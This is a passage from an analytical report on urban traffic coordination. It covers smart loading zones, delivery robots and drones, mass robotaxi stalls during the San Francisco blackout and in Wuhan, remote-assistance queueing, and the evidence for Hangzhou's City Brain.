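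Philadelphia's parking authority switched to cameras in May 2025. Registered vehicles pay 10 cents a minute, and the system sends a $51 fine to vehicles that overstay or have not registered. The authority's *PPA Expands Smart Loading Zones Following Improvements in Center City Traffic Flow* reports that speeds rose by 28% on one street and 32% on another, and commercial use of the zones rose by 97%. Compliance was only 51%. These figures come from the operator and include no comparison with similar streets. City crash data are not recent enough to show any effect on safety, according to Streetsblog USA's *Philadelphia Figured Out How to Stop Double Parking* (2026).

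An independent analysis of a similar scheme found a much smaller gain. *Do Smart Loading Zones help reduce traffic congestion?* (Tao and Qian, 2024) found that traffic speeds on nearby streets rose by 4.5% when Pittsburgh introduced its zones, after allowing for existing trends and the weather. Short zones helped, but long ones had no significant effect, possibly because enforcement was weak. The supplier, Automotus, says double-parking in Pittsburgh fell by 95%, according to Smart Cities Dive. An assessor should give more weight to the independent estimate than to the supplier's figure.

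Most cities can't make even this comparison. *Smart On-Street Parking* (2026), a survey of schemes in many cities, found that the vast majority had no measurements of traffic and parking searches from before they began.

### When every carrier picks the quietest half-hour

Better information can also create a new peak in demand. Suppose five carriers each need to send one van to a street with four loading spaces, and they all buy the same forecast, which shows 9:30 as the quietest time. If all five vans arrive then, at least one will have no loading space.

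| Arrival time | Vans in the forecast | Total if all five choose the quietest time | Total if the city assigns times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 9:30 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 10:00 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At 9:30, two vans have to double-park, although the other two periods have three free spaces between them. If the next day's forecast repeats these totals, 10:00 looks quietest. All five vans then arrive at 10:00, and three double-park. Shared traffic forecasts can destabilise route guidance in the same way.

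Neither the Seattle experiment nor the Philadelphia schemes tested this prediction. Some evidence suggests that coordination helps. In *Reducing Street Parking Search Time via Smart Assignment Strategies* (2025), a study of central Madrid, drivers in a coordinated scheme searched for 3.8 minutes in some zones at weekends, while competing drivers searched for 11.6 minutes. Part of that advantage may have come at the competing drivers' expense, so a city should measure search times for both groups.

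### Pavement robots that stop in the way

Pavement robots carry meals and groceries over short distances. A robot usually stops when it meets something unexpected. This protects the people around it from a collision, but the stopped robot can block their way. Driverless taxis have the same problem on a larger scale.

In June 2026, a DoorDash robot drove into an armed police operation in Arizona (Prada, 2026, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*). According to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, it stayed until the operation ended, and officers had to change how they approached the house. The company said the robot had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting. That may be true, but the design evidently gave the police no quick way to move it.

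Two other cases come from Hollywood. In January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot. Nobody was hurt, but a second ambulance had to finish the journey (CBS News, *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*, 2026). In the other, two robots met beside a group of responders helping a man in distress. One backed away after half a minute, while the other stood less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, according to Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*.

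A single mistake can also affect many robots. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago after leaving their station. The company blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Most became public because somebody filmed them, and nobody has published a count of obstructions per thousand trips. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official who manages the robot programme says complaints are infrequent (Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). Complaints may undercount obstructions, though, because a wheelchair user who has to turn back may not complain to the city.

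Cities have mostly responded with limited permits. Glendale, California, approved a one-year pilot in 2026 with two operators and 30 robots each, and can cancel the agreements on 30 days' notice (Butcher, *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*). Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts (CBS News, *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*). One Chicago ward refused to let the robots expand after nearly 83% of about 500 responses to a survey were strongly opposed (Futurism, *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*). The survey was voluntary, so it may not represent the ward.

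Caps and cancellation clauses limit the number of robots, but they don't help a paramedic with a robot in the way. A permit should also give emergency crews a phone number that somebody answers at once, set a maximum time for moving a robot, and require operators to keep robots out of any area the dispatch centre marks.

### How drones keep apart

Operators can keep delivery drones apart by sharing flight plans before take-off, which aviation regulators call strategic deconfliction. Each operator's software describes a flight as a series of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. A shared service compares these blocks with other operators' plans. If one drone has a block over a park from 10:02 to 10:04 and another would enter it at 10:03, the second drone's operator delays its flight or chooses another route. During the flight, the service also checks that each drone keeps to its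 plan.

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Companies that check flight plans and monitor flights would need FAA certification, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The proposal would require sharing flight plans only in some environments, such as controlled airspace, according to a guide by the company SkyTrade. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. The FAA estimates that deliveries under the rule may not start until one or two years after it is issued. Until then, US delivery drones fly under older rules for air carriers, often with exemptions.

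An emergency helicopter arrives unplanned. In principle, the aviation authority can close the area, the shared service can withdraw approved flight plans, or each drone can detect the helicopter's position signal and move away. A helicopter at 200 km/h covers 5 kilometres in 90 seconds. If the warning takes 20 seconds to reach a drone and the drone needs 60 seconds to get clear, only 10 seconds remain, and one slow operator could use them up.

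US rules on right of way between drones and crewed aircraft are unsettled. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the FAA's proposal would require crewed aircraft to give way to drones in some situations, and the agency reopened comments on right of way in January 2026. The helicopter industry association VAI had asked the FAA to address heliports and drone-traffic data in its environmental review of drone deliveries, but the agency treated both as outside the review's scope, according to VAI's *FAA pre-releases FONSI for UAS drone delivery PEA*. There is very little public evidence on how quickly several operators can clear city airspace, so a city with a hospital helipad should ask for a timed trial.

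### Two drones and one crane

Sharing flight plans doesn't protect drones from obstacles that are missing from the plans. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The federal investigators' factual record, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
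| 7:30–8:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits it |
| About 9:58 | The second drone hits it |
| Around midday | The ground crew's next scan would normally take place |

The drones' planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached an estimated 197 feet. A battery caught fire, but nobody was injured. Amazon paused its Arizona drone deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after that, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

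The factual record does not give a probable cause, but the times suggest two weaknesses. Scanning twice a day can miss a crane that goes up half an hour after a scan. And losing the first drone did not keep the second from hitting the crane nine minutes later. An operator should stop other flights on a route as soon as a drone disappears there, and resume them only when somebody knows why.

### Choosing between the city's levers

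| Lever | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Shorten stays and free up loading spaces | Customers often fix the delivery time, so drivers have little choice |
| Booking | Spread arrivals over the day | Fails if other vehicles occupy the booked space |
| Access windows | Move deliveries out of peak hours | Somebody has to be there to receive the goods |
| Data-sharing duties | Show drivers free spaces and show signals where vans have stopped | Drivers will hide illegal stops if the data lead to fines |
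| No-stopping zones | Keep signal approaches, fire stations and crossings clear | Vans may stop illegally or move the problem to the next block |

No-stopping zones are the best starting point for safety because they protect the places where a single stopped van does the most damage, but they need legal loading space nearby. Keegan and Gonzales consider steering deliveries towards the middle of the block more feasible than banning all double-parking.

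Enforcement has to be quick enough to catch short stops. New York's bus-mounted cameras lead to a fine only if two buses record the same violation more than five minutes apart. In the worked example, a van that left after five minutes would avoid the fine but still add about 17 vehicles to the queue. Some routes became slower after ticketing began, according to Gothamist's *The MTA bus routes that slowed down after cameras began ticketing*, although other changes in traffic could explain this.

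Prices and access windows work better when they also affect the customer receiving the goods. A New York trial of off-peak deliveries paid businesses about $2,000 to accept goods outside normal hours for a month, and paid carriers $300, according to Keegan and Gonzales. The city could also separate traffic data from enforcement, so that a carrier can tell the signal system about a lane it is blocking without the report being used to fine it.

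The city should also send data to van, robot and drone operators, who may not know about crane permits, road closures or emergency scenes. To test the connection, the dispatch centre can mark a mock emergency scene and time how long the last vehicle takes to leave the area or change its route.

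## Checking driverless fleets for simultaneous stops

A stopped driverless taxi blocks a traffic lane, whereas a stopped pavement robot only gets in the way of a few people. A common-cause failure, such as a fault in the fleet's shared software, can stop hundreds of taxis within an hour. An assessor needs to know which events could do this, how many vehicles would stop in traffic, and how long the operator would take to move them.

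### Why a fleet differs from the same number of drivers

Suppose that each of 800 vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance, on any given day, of stopping in a traffic lane for an hour. The average is 0.8 stops a day, whether or not the stops are independent. If they are independent, more than five vehicles stop on the same day only about once in 15 years. If all the stops have one shared cause, all 800 vehicles stop on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, and no city has enough tow trucks to move them all at once.

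Human drivers differ in how they react to a dark signal or a flooded street, but driverless vehicles with the same software tend to react alike. They also use the same map, so a closure missing from it can mislead all of them. They depend on the same remote assistance staff, the same few depots and the same mobile network, whereas a taxi driver who loses phone signal can still pull over to let an ambulance pass.

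### Stopping to ask for help

A driverless car can stand still while it waits for remote assistance. Waymo, the largest US operator, describes the process in its February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. The car's request goes to any available agent with the right training. The agent sends back information or a suggested path, which the software can accept or reject, and then becomes available for other requests. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the software resolves most questions itself before an agent replies.

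This design is sensible for a single car. A wrong guess at a dark junction could cause a serious collision, while a ten-second wait delays the drivers behind by about ten seconds. But the design assumes that somebody will answer soon and that other traffic can get past. A city-wide event can break both assumptions, because hundreds of cars need an answer at once and the streets are already full.

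If no answer comes, most vehicles are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this assumes the vehicle can leave the road without help. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that in many incidents, first responders had to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand.

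### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Goytia's *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (2025). The sequence below draws on Waymo's account of the day in a filing to the state regulator (2026), the city's response in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

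| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 | Requests to confirm that it is safe to cross dark junctions far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
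| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking a fire crew's route to a building fire; ten minutes later, they are still on hold |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking or recalling its cars |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |
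| 8:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The software sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions.

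According to city records, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city counted 42 separate incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stopped Waymos blocking public transport, and one delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. These are probably undercounts, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. But the city says it cannot fully separate the effect of the vehicles from that of the blackout.

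Waymo's account leaves two things unexplained. First, firefighters had to move a car at the substation well before the surge in requests, during the hours when Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark signals. Second, the hotline had already failed during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text. Even earlier, before the state approved Waymo's expansion, city transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of cases of robotaxis blocking traffic, according to Fortune (2025).

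### Counting stops and counting cars

During the blackout, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per vehicle. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly refers to nearly 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a different car.

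Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. The state counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total also includes waits in ordinary congestion and stops that other drivers caused. At most 23% of the 7,000 crossings can have involved a counted stop, and the true share is probably lower. But the total counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

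More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the vehicle, although some of these cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

A safety case should give the number of vehicles, the number of stops and the length of each stop. The length of the stops matters most to an ambulance crew.

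### How a queue for remote assistance grows

Suppose an operator has 15 remote assistance agents, and each request takes one agent 30 seconds. Together they can answer 30 requests a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute, which keeps six agents busy on average.

Engineers often size such a team with the Erlang-B formula, which telephone companies first used to decide how many lines they needed. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another. Under that assumption, the chance that everybody on this team is busy when a request arrives is about 1 in 1,100, so the staffing looks generous. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) examines the weakness of this assumption in drone fleets, where many aircraft can need replacing together. A blackout similarly makes many cars need advice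 at once.

If 60 requests arrive each minute for half an hour and staff answer 30 a minute, 900 of the 1,800 requests are still waiting at the end of that half hour. The last of them waits 30 minutes.

| Requests per minute | Waiting after half an hour | Wait for the last request |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Almost none | Seconds |
| 33 | 90 | 3 minutes |
| 45 | 450 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 900 | 30 minutes |

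When the surge ends, the usual 12 requests a minute still arrive, so staff reduce the backlog by only 18 a minute and need another 50 minutes to clear it.

The example slightly exaggerates the queue, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 1,200 cars and each sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. Requests start at 60 a minute but fall as cars get stuck. The queue levels off at 600 cars, because the 600 still driving send the 30 requests a minute that staff can answer. Half the fleet is then stopped in the road at any moment, and each car waits 20 minutes.

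Cutting the number of requests works faster than finding more staff. If the operator tells its vehicles that a whole district has lost power, and requests fall from 60 a minute to 24, the backlog starts to shrink. But the operator has to notice the power loss early. If it tells the vehicles after two minutes, 60 requests are waiting and staff need 10 minutes to clear them. If it tells them after ten minutes, 300 are waiting and clearing them takes 50 minutes.

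Waymo has made both changes since the blackout. An alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and the company can mark a blacked-out region so that vehicles there send fewer requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the vehicles could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them drive without the extra check. That may be true, but an assessor would also need evidence that the vehicles cross dark junctions just as safely without the check.

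Outsiders can't yet do this calculation for a real fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often vehicles send requests for help, which all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Late that evening, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis stopped in the middle of busy roads. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Apollo Go's fleet in the city at more than 1,000 driverless vehicles,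 so roughly a tenth of it stopped.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports that there were rear-end collisions and that emergency-call functions did not work in some cars.

Police blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. According to a July 2026 column on the Chinese news site ifeng, the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed response to stop where they were. The column cites no source, so an assessor should record this explanation as a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, extra remote staff would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. It would also not explain why the rest of the fleet did not stop.

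Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan, and it was still suspended 100 days later. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months but had resumed by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The ifeng column describes a draft mandatory national standard that would require driving software to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance by itself. This requirement would be useful in other countries too, because an inspector can test it by cutting the connection.

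### The November 2026 floods

On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service at about 11 a.m., but the mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff got it into the right-hand lane.

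Floods had been a known weakness for Waymo's cars for months. In April, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and set out to limit driving where flash floods could occur, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The following month, its cars had trouble on flooded streets in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests the problem may be harder to solve than it appears.

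With more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city and before the rain arrived (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). Suspending service early is a sound fallback when a storm is forecast, but it can't help with a substation fire or an earthquake, which come without warning.

The four mass stops also differ in how much the public knows about their causes, including one on 4 July 2026 that SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes:

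| Event | Cars known to have stopped | Reported cause | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Up to 829, with 1,593 stops | More confirmation requests than staff could answer, by Waymo's account | Whether failing mobile networks added to the delays |
| Wuhan | At least 100 | "System failure", according to police | Whether the cars lost their cloud connection |
| San Francisco fireworks, 4 July | About 12 | Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures; some batteries then ran out | Whether an earlier withdrawal would have saved the batteries |
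| San Francisco flood | At least 5 | Flooded streets | Whether the software refused to drive on or the cars could not move |

The first open question is whether lost connections contributed to the slow answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

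### What crash rates leave out

Operators respond to such incidents by citing their crash records. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers a large distance, and a reduction anywhere near that size would prevent many injuries. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles injured nobody.

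The record provides very little evidence about safety in a city-wide emergency, because such days contribute few of its miles. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles drive about 4 million miles a week, or 190 miles each per day. At that rate, the 829 cars in the blackout area would drive about 160,000 miles in a full day, or 0.12% of the record's 127 million miles. If they had crashed ten times as often as usual that day, the overall crash rate would have risen by only about 1%.

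Crash statistics also leave out the harm that mattered most in San Francisco. A stationary car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't add to the crash rate, because it hasn't hit anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis reduce many of the risks of human driving but disrupt emergency responses.

A good average safety record is a reason to allow the fleet on the streets, but it doesn't show how the fleet will perform in an emergency, just as a hospital's low infection rate doesn't show that its generator works. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should now require proof that operators can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings of George Mason University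 wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

### Four tests for a fleet

San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The exercises need repeating as the fleet expands. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the blackout and now has over 4,000, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising a Fast Company investigation.

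**Loss of network.** Engineers cut the connection of a few cars on a closed course, in the worst places they can reproduce: inside a junction, on a one-lane street and on an elevated road with no shoulder. A car fails if it stays in a traffic lane when it could have reached a safe place to stop. The truck company Aurora says an unanswered request should not affect safety, because its trucks would, for example, pull off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). An assessor should ask to see this happen. A simulation can then disconnect the whole fleet and check whether there is kerb space for every car that tries to pull over. It should also simulate reconnection, when hundreds of vehicles may send their requests in the same minute. If several companies use the same mobile network, the simulation should include all their fleets.

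The operator simulates its full fleet in a city where a third of the traffic signals have failed, and counts the requests that vehicles send to staff each minute. The fleet fails the test if there are more requests than the smallest shift can answer. Engineers should run the simulation both with and without the blackout region marked on the map, because somebody may mark it late or draw the boundary wrongly. They should also compare near-collisions at junctions with failed signals, with and without the confirmation check.

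**Hotline surge.** The 31 calls in San Francisco came over about five hours, or roughly one every ten minutes. A hotline with its own staff should cope easily with that. But at the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed hotline answers, so load on one service affected the other. The test should therefore flood remote assistance with simulated requests while dispatchers make ten hotline calls in ten minutes. It should time each call until the caller reaches somebody who can get the car moved. The law determines whether responders may also order the vehicle moved or move it themselves, but they shouldn't have to do so because nobody answered the hotline.

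**Mass retrieval.** With nine recovery crews and 40 minutes per car, including travel, 63 retrievals take seven rounds, or 4 hours and 40 minutes. If congestion doubles the time per car, the retrievals take more than nine hours. The operator should rehearse with fewer cars at rush hour, clear those on emergency routes first, and use the measured time per car to estimate the total. Some of the cars should have flat batteries, because on 4 July Waymo needed tow trucks as well as its own roadside crews. At least one depot should be without power. The exercise ends when the last car is out of the traffic lanes, which may be hours after the operator stops taking passengers.

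## Deciding how closely to connect the systems

After testing its signals, dispatch software, delivery operators and driverless fleets, a city usually knows where one system would do better by taking account of another. The city can ask the owners to respect agreed limits, let a centre set targets for them, or give one program control of everything. Closer connection lets the systems solve more problems together but also gives a fault more ways to spread.

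### Three arrangements

With agreed limits, separate systems keep their own objectives but must not exceed set figures, such as the number of vehicles an app may divert onto a street. In a layered arrangement, a central controller sets targets, such as how much traffic may enter a district, and local controllers decide how to meet them. A central optimiser collects all the data and makes every decision.

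| | Separate, with agreed limits | Layered | Central optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can coordinate | Side effects that the owners already know and can measure | Shared quantities, such as the flow into a district | Any trade-off that its model includes |
| What it must know | Each owner's own data and the limits | Totals for each area, and whether local controllers meet their targets | The current state and plans of every system |
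| How a fault spreads | Along the street, often unnoticed by the next owner | A wrong target reaches many junctions, but local checks can reject it | A wrong input or a crash can affect every system at once |
| Who is accountable | Each owner for its system; the agreement must name somebody for the limits | The centre for its targets, local operators for meeting them | One operator on paper, although suppliers and data providers may cause the fault |

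In the first worked example, an app sent 150 extra vehicles an hour along a side street that had room for only 80. Under an agreed limit of 50, the street still has room for 30 more vehicles an hour, and the other 100 drivers stay on the slow motorway.

A centre that can also monitor the main road might raise the limit to 100. The junction would then move two seconds of green time to the side street, leaving a margin of 20 on the side street and 40 on the main road.

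A central optimiser can serve all 150 by giving the main road 40.5 seconds and the side street 37.5. The side street can then pass 750 vehicles an hour, which exactly matches its demand. If the detectors miss 20 vehicles an hour, a queue grows. The optimiser helps the most drivers but leaves no spare capacity to absorb errors, unless somebody sets it to keep a reserve.

### The case for joint control

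The best-known advocate of close connection is Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and helped launch Hangzhou's City Brain in 2016. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the UN cities programme UN-Habitat, that "the greatest distance in the world is between traffic lights and traffic cameras." Cameras recorded the traffic all day while the lights followed preset programs, because departments did not share data. Wang and colleagues want every city department to identify its own "camera" and "traffic light" and connect them.

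Kong Xiangjie, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University of Technology, similarly argued at a public event in August 2026 that vehicles, roads, networks, computing and people have to work together. Kong used Braess's paradox as an illustration.

The reasoning is sound, because a joint controller can take account of the problems that separate systems cause one another. In the earlier paradox example, drivers who each chose the fastest route took 41 minutes, and a controller that assigned routes could cut the average to 34.6 minutes. But closing the new link would have cut it to 35. An agreed limit, such as a closed link, can therefore give nearly all the benefit of central control, so an assessor should ask a supplier to compare its product with the best simple limit as well as with the present situation.

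At the same event, the traffic engineer Hu Linglong said that weather, unexpected events and unreliable equipment make real roads much harder than the laboratory.

### Perrow's warning and the high-reliability reply

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the classic case against close connection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, with little slack and few alternative ways to proceed. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident when several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add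 complexity.

Perrow also argued that organisations struggle to manage systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires giving the people close to the system freedom to investigate surprises, while tight coupling requires fast, central control.

In October 1992, London's ambulance service moved in the direction Perrow warned about when it merged three divisions and removed the paper backup on the same morning. Wang's hope that a city could one day run on a tenth of the resources it uses now raises a similar concern, because some resources that look wasted are spare capacity, such as the extra green time that helps a junction recover from an ambulance call.

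The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that ran hazardous, closely connected operations with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, the formal hierarchy runs routine work, but during busy flight operations authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. The crews train constantly and check one another's work, which lets them be both centralised and decentralised.

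This is good evidence that close connection need not end in disaster. But a carrier has one command and a crew that practises together every day, whereas a city's navigation companies, police and ambulance crews answer to different employers and may rehearse together once a year. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents despite an apparently excellent record, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

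Neither theory gives the probability of an accident in a particular city. Perrow's is also hard to refute, because an accident could always follow a long safe period. Together, the theories suggest that the organisations should keep more slack between their systems unless they can practise together often and let a junior employee stop the system.

### What Hangzhou connected

Hangzhou asked Alibaba for help with its traffic in April 2016 and launched City Brain that October. *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020) describes a first version that used data from cameras and signals to adjust green times, and could create a run of green lights for emergency vehicles. By 2018, City Brain covered three districts with 1,300 signals, about a quarter of the crossroads there, and took data from 3,500 cameras (Caprotti and Liu, 2020).

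City Brain also sent incident alerts directly to the phones of 200 traffic police officers, without a dispatcher. It reported more than 2,500 incidents a day, with a stated accuracy of 95%. If the other 5% were wrong, about 125 false reports a day could each send an officer to the wrong place. One taxi driver told the researchers that the cameras could misread a pedestrian's movements and lead to a fine and penalty points. When the same cameras are used for police dispatch and traffic enforcement, a single detection error can therefore affect both where officers are sent and a driver's licence.

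Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* describes wider ambitions, including adjusting bus frequencies and controlling taxi dispatch. None of these accounts describes a single citywide calculation that weighs ambulances, buses and ordinary traffic against each other, so City Brain is weak evidence for or against a true central optimiser.

### What Hangzhou gained

Alibaba reported that average speeds rose by 15.3%. That figure applies to roads with 128 controlled junctions, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. Those junctions would be only about 2.5% of the crossroads in the three districts City Brain covered in 2018.

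In the most quoted claim, reported by CNN (2019), Alibaba credited City Brain with Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities. A city's rank is a poor measure of its congestion because it also depends on congestion in every other city. In 2015, Shanghai fell from first to eighth in a similar ranking, although the mapping company that compiled it calculated that peak congestion had dropped by only about 3%. Residents interviewed by Liu Dong (2015), a Shanghai journalist, suspected that other cities had become worse, while the mapping company credited new restrictions on cars from outside the city. *The Rationality Assessment and Optimization of the Graded Traffic Restricted Zone*, by Feng, Peng and Guo, describes number-plate restrictions on driving in Hangzhou too, so City Brain was not the only possible cause of Hangzhou's fall in the ranking.

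Wang and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that the number of cars rose by 65% while the congestion index stayed about the same. But they also report that only 10% of cars in two typical Chinese cities were on the road at peak hours, so car ownership can grow much faster than traffic.

The evidence on ambulances is weaker. *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) reports that in a planned field test in October 2018, an ambulance covered seven kilometres and 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour. One run cannot show how the system performs when several ambulances need conflicting green lights. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that Hangzhou's ambulances reach hospital in half the legal time limit, but they may have been well within that limit before City Brain.

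Independent researchers have confirmed much less than the publicity suggests. Caprotti and Liu visited the city and interviewed executives, officials and two taxi drivers, but did not measure traffic. They point out that the reported successes are mostly technical and cover days or weeks. Guo and Leong's *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* found better traffic efficiency in pilot corridors, but this does not establish the effect on the rest of the city. A safety case could cite City Brain to show that a city can connect these systems, but not that connecting them makes ambulances faster or streets safer.

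### From traffic control to a data platform

City Brain's role has since grown far beyond traffic. EHangzhou's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) describes how it supported the city's health codes during the pandemic. In April 2020, the company behind it told Chongqing Daily that nearly 6,000 connected software interfaces handled more than 6 million requests a day. City Brain now links data from over 50 departments and supports parking, tourism and business subsidies, so it looks more like a shared data platform than a single controller.

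A shared platform can still create hidden couplings, because a parking service and an ambulance route may depend on the same servers. Newer devices add further couplings. In May 2026, Hangzhou deployed 15 traffic robots whose hand signals follow the lights, while human officers keep the more complex duties, according to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026). If a light is wrong, a robot that copies it would repeat the mistake, whereas an officer who notices can wave traffic through against it.

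### Shanghai, Beijing and New York

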